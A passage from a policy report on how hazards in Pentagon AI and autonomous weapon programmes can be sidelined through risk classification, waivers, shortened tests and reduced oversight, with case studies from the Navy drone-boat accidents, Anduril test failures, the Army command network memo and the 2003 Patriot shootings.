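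For software, programmes therefore also use a scheme that leaves out probability. Engineers grade how much control the software has over the hardware, from full autonomy to none, and combine this with severity to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. If a programme skips any of that work, the manager must record the gap as a risk, and the risk counts as high if the software is autonomous and could kill someone. The manager must then document a decision either to pay for the work or to prepare a formal request to accept the high risk. On paper this is a strong protection, because the request goes to the acquisition executive.

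The risk assigned to missing work depends, however, on how the engineers classify the software. Suppose the drone's classifier only produces a list of suggested targets and an operator approves each attack. If the engineers treat the list as information that influences the operator, missing work counts as a medium risk, which the programme manager can accept. A stricter engineer might object that a list of targets is safety-critical information, for which the standard has a more demanding category. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, an operator's approval can be a weak safeguard, so the more lenient classification may understate how much control the software has.

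Even a programme that does all the work learns less about a neural network than about ordinary software. The most rigorous level includes an analysis of the code, but a neural network's code reveals little about which vehicles the network will misidentify. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, explains that engineers traditionally check software against a specification of what it should do in each situation. For AI, the specification is often implicit in the training data, and no practical dataset covers every event in the physical world.

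The standard predates most of this technology, and Green noted in 2023 that it had no guidance on machine learning. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps of various kinds in the standard by October 2024, and the Air Force was to prepare a new edition if the Pentagon approved one. Until there is better guidance, programme staff have to use their own judgement. Some will be cautious, and an engineer who grades every uncertain hazard as high can delay a useful system for months.

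### Keeping a hazard out of the log, or out of sight

A hazard may stay out of the log because nobody was required to look for it. When a contract cites the safety standard, its definitions and general requirements bind the contractor, but each of the standard's 25 tasks applies only if the contract names it. One of these tasks is a safety review of design changes, deficiency reports and waiver requests. A programme that omits this task must still manage its hazards, but the contract doesn't give anyone at the supplier the specific job of checking how each software update affects them.

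A system's requirements can also leave out safety. In the GAO's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, KJZZ reports. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when a service can still change a requirement fairly cheaply.

Cutting a test short can hide a hazard without anybody lying. Suppose testers put a dummy on the landing spot and repeatedly land the drone in dust. If the software fails to detect the dummy one time in 20, 60 landings have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If the manager cuts the trial to 20 landings to save time, there is a 36 per cent chance of no failures. The manager could then report truthfully that the drone had passed every dust test. If the test is instead postponed until after the purchase, the service will already have paid for the drones and units will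 have trained with them, so acting on a bad result will cost much more.

A waiver removes the test altogether, and the official who signs it relies largely on the request's description of the hazard. The standard lists a report format for a waiver's safety effects, but a contractor has to supply the report only if the contract calls for it. Without that report, the official may see how many weeks the waiver would save but not why the test was in the plan.

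Programmes can also choose one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition pathways, which are for urgent needs, rapid prototyping and software. The 2020 instruction lets programmes on these pathways tailor the written evaluation that summarises their hazards to the schedule and performance requirements. It contains no similar allowance for the signatures, so a serious hazard would still go to the programme executive officer, who might have a less detailed evaluation to read before signing.

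Sometimes the programme promises to fix the problem after fielding. Each hazard in the log has a target risk, which is the level the manager plans to reach after the fixes. Suppose the drone's landing hazard is a serious risk today and will be a medium one after the next software release. Users face the serious risk until then, so the programme executive officer should be the one to accept it. If the office uses the target level instead, the programme manager can accept the risk and the drone can be fielded. If the release is then a year late, soldiers will spend that year exposed to a serious risk that only the programme manager has accepted.

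Finally, staff may stop raising concerns. A tester who has seen three deficiency reports lead nowhere may decide not to write a fourth. This silence is harder to detect than the other routes because it leaves no document. An unspoken concern counts as sidelined only if a required check would have found the hazard anyway. There is no good public measure of how often testers in military AI programmes keep quiet.

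### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy, a memorandum the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, affects several of these routes. It orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects". These include AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the GenAI.mil platform for three million military and civilian staff.

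Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth lists things he wants the department to eliminate because they hinder rapid experimentation and fielding. They include obstacles to sharing data, slow contracting and hiring, and authorisations to operate, which certify that a system is secure enough for a government network. The list also includes "test and evaluation and certification". He tells officials to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war.

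He created a Barrier Removal Board to remove these obstacles, which meets monthly under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The board can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one that Congress has not written into law, and can escalate other obstacles to more senior officials. This power is broad, since the safety standard, the instruction on who signs for each risk, and Directive 3000.09 are all Pentagon documents. The board can't waive operational testing for the largest weapon programmes, because Congress requires it. The unclassified memorandum doesn't specify whether the board could waive a rule about risk acceptance. It also doesn't require the board to hear from safety staff, record the hazard behind a waived requirement, or publish its waivers.

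The memorandum also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to do this is to be a "primary procurement criterion". This target leaves testers little time, only nine days if security checks and installation take three weeks, though it doesn't oblige every unit to adopt every new model.

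In the best-known sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to work on the basis that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. In a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted by KJZZ, he made the same comparison soon after complaining about committee cycles that last months or years. He may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, in which case the sentence is about bureaucracy and has little to do with how AI systems behave.

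The strategy gives officials more reason to deploy a system than to report a problem with it. The Chief Digital and AI Office must report monthly to the deputy secretary on how fast the Pace-Setting Projects deploy. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The memorandum does not require an equivalent monthly report on hazards. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", and a tester who finds a problem with a Pace-Setting Project might reasonably wonder whether reporting it would count as blocking progress.

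The memorandum's "Responsible AI" section contains the "any lawful use" order and rejects models with ideological "tuning", but it doesn't discuss reliability or testing. All existing AI policy guidance has to be brought into line with the memorandum.

The early results suggest that waivers are not enough. War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, reported that the department missed its own July deadline for the projects' first demonstrations and made no statement on their status. It also found that the June presidential memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI but did not name an office to check for this or direct any money to the work. The two obvious candidates, the Responsible AI Division and the test office, have both lost staff. The magazine argued that the board cannot solve a capacity problem with waivers.

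### Sidelining or an open decision about risk

Hegseth had the authority to set the department's policy, and he explained his strategy in a public document that Congress and voters can dispute. Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* that the strategy treats procedural safeguards as liabilities and gives no real guidance on complying with the laws of armed conflict. Those laws still apply, and the contract clause Hegseth ordered covers only lawful uses. But a programme office under pressure to move quickly would find little in the memorandum to suggest that it should slow down to comply with them.

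An open policy of taking more risk is not a risk acceptance for any particular system. When Hegseth signed the memorandum, he knew nothing about a drone that fails to detect soldiers in dust, so he can't have knowingly accepted that hazard. If the drone's manager closed a deficiency report by citing "Speed Wins", the concern would still be unanswered.

Whether the board sidelines a concern therefore depends, as with any waiver, on whether each request describes the known hazard, such as the missed dummy, or only the weeks the waiver would save. The board's power to waive requirements may not include the authority to accept a hazard, in which case the programme would still need the usual signature.

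Secrecy matters more for these waivers than for the strategy. Hegseth's general view of risk is public, but there appears to be no public list of the board's waivers. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the board has mostly been removing duplicate paperwork or cancelling tests.

### The case for moving faster

The strongest argument for speed is that delay can kill people too. Suppose a system that warns troops of incoming drones would save four soldiers a month, but has a fault that would kill one. Three more months of testing would find and remove the fault. Fielding the system at once would save a net three lives a month, so the delay would lose nine lives. The corrected system would then save one more life a month than the faulty one, and would need nine months of use to make up for the delay. If engineers could fix the fault while troops were already using the system, waiting would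 be even harder to justify. The calculation assumes that somebody knows the fault kills one soldier a month and not ten, and testing is one of the main ways to find out.

Current and former officials also make a wider military argument for speed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the board, says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Plumb and Horowitz (2025), two former Pentagon officials, made a more detailed case in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, a few months before the strategy came out. They argue that the contest with China will depend on which military adopts AI widely, and that the Pentagon too often leaves working tools stuck in trials. As a counterexample, they describe a programme to connect military operations centres, in which troops worked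 directly with engineers. The programme produced a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later. They say validated tools of this kind are accurate enough to save lives.

Plumb and Horowitz call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy", partly because they say human oversight and rules about who is accountable already guard against catastrophic risks. Their argument is therefore hard to use in support of a board that can waive such rules. Jin (2025) likewise proposes a process for checking AI systems that is meant to let the Pentagon field them faster without overlooking critical risks.

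Some of the old requirements were a waste of time. Despite its criticisms, War on the Rocks describes the removal of non-statutory barriers as long overdue. A single authorisation to operate can take 12 to 18 months, which might be tolerable for software that rarely changes but makes little sense for models that change every few weeks. Dropping a duplicate check does not sideline a concern, provided the first check covered the same version under the same conditions.

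The last argument is that armed forces already have good reasons to want safe weapons. In SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that the public underestimates how cautious the US military is about new technology. She says commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian casualties and attacks on the wrong targets because they want their missions to succeed. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". He said this while his superior was pressing for speed, which is some evidence that senior officers can still voice caution in public.

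The incentive also has practical effects. A unit whose drone keeps crashing will complain, and its soldiers may stop using it. The troops also have a formal say, because their representative must agree to serious and high risks. They lose that say when a programme regrades a hazard to medium, as in the landing example.

### Where military incentives are weaker

This argument works best for frequent faults that hurt the army's own side. It is weaker when the victims are civilians, even if the commander cares a great deal about them. In the invented example of the retrained classifier, version 2 recognised more tanks under camouflage nets but also labelled more lorries as tanks. A commander would notice the extra tanks within days but might never learn about the mislabelled lorries, because a burnt-out vehicle seen from the air can easily be recorded as a tank.

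The safety procedure only partly makes up for this. The standard has referred to civilian harm since 2023, and the severity table rates a hazard as catastrophic if it could kill anyone, civilian or soldier. But the user representative who must agree to the risk speaks for a military command, and no one has the equivalent job of speaking for civilians such as the lorry driver.

Allies are in a better position than civilians. An allied army knows when it has lost a vehicle, and it can complain to the government whose drone destroyed it. American commanders also have a direct interest in not shooting at allied forces, because they depend on them in many operations. But the developers may have few pictures of allied vehicles to train the classifier on, and the ally does not sign off at any stage of the American process.

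Rare faults are hard for a commander to notice even when they hurt his own soldiers. At the lower estimate, the landing hazard would injure one soldier for every 2,000 drones over their lifetimes. A commander with 50 drones would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing an injury before they wear out, and he could sincerely report that the drone is safe. Across a fleet of 10,000 drones, the same fault would injure about five soldiers. To find the fault before fielding, the Army would need the dust flights and an honest grade in the log, and both depend largely on Pentagon rules that Congress hasn't written into law.

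## What audits and publicised failures have shown

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the closest thing to a public check on the Responsible AI tenets. It covers ten projects and relies heavily on a survey of officials, so it is better evidence about procedures than about what happened to any particular warning. Evidence about particular warnings comes mainly from accidents, failed tests and a leaked memorandum. Four such cases have enough public detail to compare with the definition of sidelining, and only the oldest comes close to meeting it.

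### Who answered the GAO's survey

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) explains that the auditors asked each of ten Pentagon components (services, agencies and commands) about one project, or "use case". This fits both KJZZ's description of ten officials who each worked on a weapon or tool and the reference to ten components in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The answers that the press quoted most describe single projects, so "four in ten" means four projects in four different parts of the Pentagon. A few questions were about the component as a whole. For example, six components said that sharing tools and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

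Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a small news site, lists the ten. They are the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three agencies that deal with intelligence, imagery and weapons of mass destruction, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. Their projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

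The auditors selected the components and did not draw the projects at random. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the auditors or the components then picked each project. If the components did, they had a reason to pick projects they were proud of, which would make the results look better than average.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, about five months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy, so it can't show whether the strategy made anyone less careful. The press still reported the results in October 2026 as news about his Pentagon. The auditors updated their summaries of the projects to March 2026.

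### How little ten projects can show

Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and the other four said they had not. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after fielding, while the other seven expected someone would.

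Pentagon officials told the GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and they thought the true number was probably higher. The survey's percentages cannot be applied to all of these use cases, because the ten projects were not a random sample and the results would have been too imprecise even if they had been.

| Answer | Projects in the survey | 95% interval for all projects | Out of 378 |
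|---|---|---|---|
| Had identified operational risks | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 99 to 332 |
| Requirements not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% | 46 to 279 |
| Didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 25 to 247 |

The intervals come from the binomial distribution. For example, four of the ten sampled projects had misaligned requirements. If 12 per cent of all projects had this problem, a random sample of ten would contain four or more of them about 2.5 per cent of the time. If 74 per cent had it, a sample would contain four or fewer about as often. Any share between these two is reasonably compatible with the result, so misalignment could affect a small minority of projects or most of them. To estimate the share to within about ten percentage points, the auditors would have needed a random sample of around 75 projects.

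The real uncertainty is larger because the sample wasn't random. Taking one project from each component also gives small components too much weight. If the Army had 80 projects and Cyber Command had five, a Cyber Command project would be 16 times as likely as an Army one to be surveyed, even if each component chose its project at random. The GAO cautioned that the survey can't be used to estimate how common its findings are across the department.

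This survey of ten projects is enough to show that not every Pentagon AI project writes its requirements to fit the tenets, since four officials said that theirs did not.

### What the answers reveal about sidelining

The tenets are only advice, so a project can ignore one without anyone having sidelined a concern. A misaligned requirement also isn't in itself a reason to think a particular system will fail. KJZZ reported that some of the projects were still at an early stage.

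The wording of the answer is also unclear. KJZZ reports that the requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and EconoTimes that *no* requirements were. An official could truthfully give that answer about a requirements document that conflicts with the tenets, or about one that never mentions them. Suppose the Army wrote its requirement for the drone with the vehicle classifier in 2019, two years before the tenets existed, and allowed the classifier to label no more than 3 per cent of civilian lorries as tanks. The document would not mention the tenets, but the testers would still have a safety limit to measure the drone against. Another programme could cite all six tenets in its requirements and then cut the dust flights from its schedule.

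The six projects with known risks are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A programme ought to find risks, so a "yes" may be the more reassuring answer. The four projects that had found none might be too new to have run realistic tests, they might be harmless office software, or their teams might not have looked very hard. The survey's published answers don't show whether anyone fixed or accepted the risks.

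The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying in principle. Without monitoring, a fault introduced by a software update, as in the retrained classifier example, could go unnoticed for months. But an official who doesn't know about monitoring may be years away from fielding anything.

Two of the written responses bear more directly on secrecy. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny. If so, the teams whose work is hardest for outsiders to check also have less help in finding hazards themselves. Secrecy would then weaken safety without anybody deciding to ignore a warning, because hazards might go unnoticed. The Air Force complained that it had too little insight into the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models.

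More encouragingly, every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to, and seven had taken steps towards specific oversight activities. Those steps varied widely, and a body set up in guidance may or may not have stopped an unsafe system.

### The office behind the tenets

The Pentagon has also been short of people to help projects apply the tenets. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for this work in the Chief Digital and AI Office, including an AI ethicist. Three were filled in February 2026, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. With more than a hundred reported use cases each, the three staff can hardly have examined many closely.

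The main forum for discussing such problems, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered most or all of the survey period. Officials from four components told the auditors that they had difficulties during the gap that joint work might have eased. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out how other components did it. Officials said that other work had taken priority over the meetings, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risk. Some of that work may have done more for safety than the meetings would have.

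In 2022 the Pentagon drew up a plan of 64 actions to put the tenets into practice, and 29 of them (45 per cent) were still incomplete in April 2026. The plan was mainly about developing tools, processes and resources, so this figure doesn't measure how many safety checks go undone. A project can test a drone properly before the department has finished its toolkit. One of the first actions the department completed was having each component name a Responsible AI lead. The unfinished actions show that the department gave the tenets a low priority, but they don't show what any project did about a known fault.

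Until August 2025, the head of the Chief Digital and AI Office reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office now sits under the research and engineering chief, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. One official now supervises both the staff who promote the tenets and the board that can waive the department's rules. According to the GAO, officials described the Responsible AI Division's job as building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while also streamlining policy barriers, which suggests that the two aims were already mixed.

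The auditors recommended that the office give the council a charter setting out its duties and meeting schedule, and deal with its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to draw any conclusion.

### The Navy's drone boats

In the summer of 2025 the US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats off California. The Pentagon was hurrying to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August of that year under a programme called Replicator. In the earlier accident, a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

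The collision came in July, a few weeks later, in a separate test involving one Saronic boat and one BlackSea boat. One boat stopped unexpectedly, and while officials were trying to fix its software, the other ran into it. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching at high speed, hitting a wave, riding over the other's foredeck and apparently carrying on. Published accounts report no injuries. The footage can't show whether the moving boat's software failed to detect the obstacle, detected it too late or had no instruction to avoid it.

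A person with direct knowledge of the accidents told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both. One cause was a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software, which came from other companies. Each supplier could have tested its own part carefully and still missed such a fault.

At least one of the hazards, that a drone might start to drive itself too early, was evidently known beforehand. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, a blog post that quotes a longer account of the towing accident, the drones' engines were to stay in neutral while support vessels towed them out to sea, and nobody was to enable the autonomy software until the drones were far enough from shore. But this precaution seems to have been a procedure, and the Pentagon's safety standard advises programmes not to rely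 on procedures alone for a hazard that could kill. A physical lock on the throttle might have been safer. Perhaps an official considered that option and accepted the remaining risk, in which case the hazard log should contain a signature.

The Navy kept testing drone boats after the towing accident. After the collision, according to two of Reuters' sources, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy also put the office that buys the boats under review because of a series of setbacks. The pause and the review suggest that people inside the military took the failures seriously, at least by then.

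DefenseScoop first reported the towing accident. Reuters revealed the collision on 20 August, about a month after it happened, using videos and a dozen sources. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. But in April the Navy's buying office had announced on LinkedIn a successful demonstration of the control software, calling it "a major step forward". An outsider who relied on official announcements would have learned about the demonstration but not about either accident.

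The case would meet the definition of sidelining a concern if the Navy investigated the towing accident, found a fault in how the autonomy software communicated with the boats, and then ran the July test without fixing the fault or accepting the risk. It would not if the collision had a different cause that no required check would have found. The published evidence is consistent with both accounts.

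### Anduril's failed tests

In late November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters reported that weapons made by Anduril had failed in tests, and the *Journal* also reported failures in combat. According to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, the *Journal* found that more than a dozen drone boats had failed during a Navy exercise off California in May. A mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, an unmanned jet fighter, in a ground test that summer, and an August test of Anvil, a system for stopping hostile drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukraine's security service found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and its soldiers stopped using them in 2024.

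These failures have little in common apart from the manufacturer. A damaged engine is a mechanical problem, while a drone can crash because of a faulty motor, enemy jamming or bad software. The Ukrainian case is a fairly good example of how soldiers provide a practical check by refusing to use a weapon that doesn't work, though the public heard about it at least ten months after they had stopped using it.

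Anduril's main reply was that a developer is supposed to find failures in testing. A company representative told Reuters that they were "a natural – and intentional – part of that process". After Reuters asked for comment, Anduril also published a blog post about problems with Altius, another drone called Ghost, and Lattice, its command-and-control software. The argument about testing is a strong defence of most of the failures. A company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too gently, and engineers who find a fault on a test range can fix it before a war. The fire burned land, but it is not evidence that anybody had ignored a warning.

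The company also said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but didn't say how those flights had gone. Reuters couldn't determine how many had failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the hours. Even a complete count of crashes wouldn't show how reliable the current model is, because the total includes different versions flown in different conditions.

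Only the boats give reason to suspect that safety concerns were sidelined. During the May exercise, sailors working beside the boats warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. The towing accident and then the collision followed weeks later, again off California. These events are weak evidence that the Navy ignored the sailors, because the sailors were complaining about boats that ran Anduril's software, whereas the contract that the Defense Innovation Unit paused was with L3Harris. The Navy may have dealt with the sailors' complaint in June and then run into an unrelated fault in another company's product.

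The blog post doesn't settle this, because a developer can honestly report that it has learned from a failure even if the Navy still has an open deficiency report. An investigator would want the sailors' warning, any change the Navy or Anduril made in response, and the results of a new test. The warning took about six months to reach the public.

The press coverage also shows how hard such failures are to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and uses AI to write its explanations. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* classifies one outlet's copy of the Reuters story as an AI incident, in which harm has occurred, and another outlet's copy, with the same headline and about the same crashes, as a hazard, in which harm might occur.

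### The Army's command network

In July 2025 the Army hired a team led by Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft to build a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control network, which is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In a memorandum dated 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, warned that the Army could not control which data each user saw, track what users did, or confirm that the software was secure. Chiulli recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access to it.

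Breaking Defense and other news organisations reported the memorandum about four weeks later. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memorandum was part of a process that had helped the service sort through and reduce the vulnerabilities. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

The faults were ordinary computer security problems and had little to do with how an AI model behaves. They still matter for military AI, because an enemy could alter the data that a targeting model on an insecure network receives. The model might then recommend the wrong building even while working exactly as it had in testing.

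If the Army's account is right, the concern was far from sidelined. A senior official stated it bluntly in writing, and the people responsible began fixing the problem within weeks, while the system was still a prototype. The public has seen much of the warning but has only the word of the Army and its suppliers for the fix. A list of who could open which files before and after the fix would be strong evidence, and the Army could probably publish a summary once the flaws were fixed without helping an enemy much. It is also hard to tell whether the leak made the Army move faster.

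### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its software classifies what the radar tracks using fixed rules about features such as speed and flight path. It doesn't learn from data as a modern classifier does, but its crew face a similar problem. They have very little time to decide whether to trust a label on a screen, and in automatic mode the system can fire unless they intervene.

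On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. The next day an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

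The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in May 2004. The board concluded that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. It also found that the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its full communications equipment. No single fault explains the shooting, since the crew might well have held their fire if the transponder had worked or the radio link to other units had been better, even though the system had misidentified the aircraft.

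People inside the US military had seen some of these weaknesses before the war. In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the means of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had worked badly in Iraq and in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough fix. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, wrote in 2016 that operational testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. According to Scharre, the Army had neither corrected this fault nor covered it in operator training.

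This case is much closer to sidelining than the other three. Testers had found the hazard, the programme had had time to respond, and the fault was still there when the crew fired at the Tornado. It may not fully meet the definition, because an official with the authority to do so may have read the test results and accepted the risk, perhaps reasoning that stricter criteria would let through some real missiles that would kill Patriot crews. That reasoning would have been defensible, but it would be hard to explain why nobody then warned the operators. Without a record of such a decision, sidelining is the more likely explanation.

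Secrecy played a smaller part than one might expect. The shootings became public almost at once because they killed three airmen from two countries, whose governments had to explain the deaths. Britain ran its own inquiry and published the results, an advantage that allies have over civilians when a weapon hits the wrong target. The earlier warnings took at least 14 months to become widely known, but the Army's own officers could see the exercise results for years and did not get the problem fixed. Outside pressure might have helped them, but a lack of information inside the service was not the main obstacle.

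The table compares the four cases.

| Case | What insiders knew beforehand | What they decided | How it became public | Did anyone sideline a concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | A drone might start to drive itself under tow | To keep the autonomy software off near shore; to go on testing after the first accident; to pause a software contract after the second | Press reports based on insiders and video, about a month after the collision | Not established; it depends on what the Navy did between the accidents |
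| Anduril tests, 2025 | Sailors had warned of safety violations and possible deaths during the May boat exercise | Unclear for the boats; Anduril says that failures are a normal part of development | Press reports, about six months after the sailors' warning | Possible for the boats; no good evidence for the other tests |
| Army command network, 2025 | The chief technology officer had rated the prototype "very high risk" | To reduce the vulnerabilities, according to the Army | Leaked memorandum, after about four weeks | No, if the Army's account is correct |
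| Patriot shootings, 2003 | Exercises and tests had shown problems with identification and classification | To field the system without an adequate fix | The shootings almost at once; the earlier warnings through later inquiries and research, after 14 months or more | Probably, unless an authorised official had knowingly accepted the risk |

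## Official channels that can bring a concern to light

Journalists, helped by insiders and a leaked memorandum, were the first to tell the public about all three of the 2025 cases. The Pentagon's test office, the services' lawyers, the inspectors general, the GAO and the defence committees of Congress are official channels for finding such problems. They can all see files that the public can't, and any of them might come across a tester's warning that a drone fails in dust.

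| Channel | What starts it | What it can see | Who receives the findings | What the public learns | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test office | A programme's place on its oversight list | Test plans, data and results | Defence secretary and Congress | An unclassified annual report, until the Pentagon took the reports off its website | Too few staff; most fast-track programmes are not on the list |
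| Legal review | A plan to develop or buy a weapon | What the programme gives the lawyers | Officials buying the weapon | Almost nothing | Lawyers depend on the programme's evidence |
| Inspector general | A complaint, a request from Congress or the office's own decision | Most of the department's records | Defence secretary and Congress | Many reports, some with passages removed | The secretary can stop some secret inquiries |
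| GAO | A law or a request from Congress | Records and interviews | Congress | Most unclassified reports | Audits take months and bind nobody |
| Defence committees | Notices that the law requires, audits and hearings | Classified reports and briefings | Other members of Congress | Whatever the committees release | They depend on the Pentagon to tell them |

### How the test office works

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the test office after scandals over poor testing, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. Members of both armed services committees recounted this history in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 August 2026, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Congress required the office's director to report to both the defence secretary and Congress, which makes it harder for a military service to keep a bad result to itself.

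The services run the tests and write the first evaluations. The test office checks their plans beforehand and writes its own assessment, which may disagree with theirs. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office makes sure testers designed and ran a test correctly and drew conclusions that the data support (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, 2025).

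If the office had the drone with the vehicle classifier on its oversight list, it could object to a test plan with no dust flights. If the programme manager later cut the flights, the office could tell the defence secretary and Congress that the testing was inadequate. For the largest programmes, the law bars full-rate production until the director has reported on the operational tests. But the director can't forbid a service from fielding a weapon, so the office's influence depends a good deal on who reads its reports. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" because the press picks up its annual report and Congress pays attention.

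By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its official website, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. This leaves the press with less material to draw on. Since the reports were unclassified, the need to protect secrets doesn't obviously explain their removal. The lawmakers say Congress always intended the public to have them, but the passage of law they quote only requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on sharing. If the director keeps doing so, any member could publish the report, but outsiders would depend on a member choosing to publish it.

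### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive). He also ended its contractor support, which had involved another 100 to 200 people, many of them engineers and analysts at non-profit research centres. He said the changes would save about $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the results. Its figures show that the office later regained some of the authorised civilian posts it had lost.

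| Part of the test office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The lawmakers' letter cites another slide from the audit, which gives a starting figure of 126 authorised civilian posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) likewise reported a loss of nearly 100. It is unclear why the starting figures differ, but both counts fall to 30 in the month after the order.

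The office also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The GAO attributes this to several factors, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it. The office went from about three programmes per civilian post (265 programmes and 89 posts) to nearly four (173 programmes and 45 posts), and it would have almost six if it had kept the longer list. These ratios understate the change because they leave out the contractors.

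Dropping a programme from the list keeps the workload down but removes an independent check on the programme. The service still tests the weapon, but nobody from the test office reviews the plan, and Congress gets no second opinion on the results.

### What the GAO found in June 2026

Each of the test office's "action officers" follows particular weapon programmes. The officers told the GAO that they now had more programmes to follow, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. They also said the loss of expertise made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

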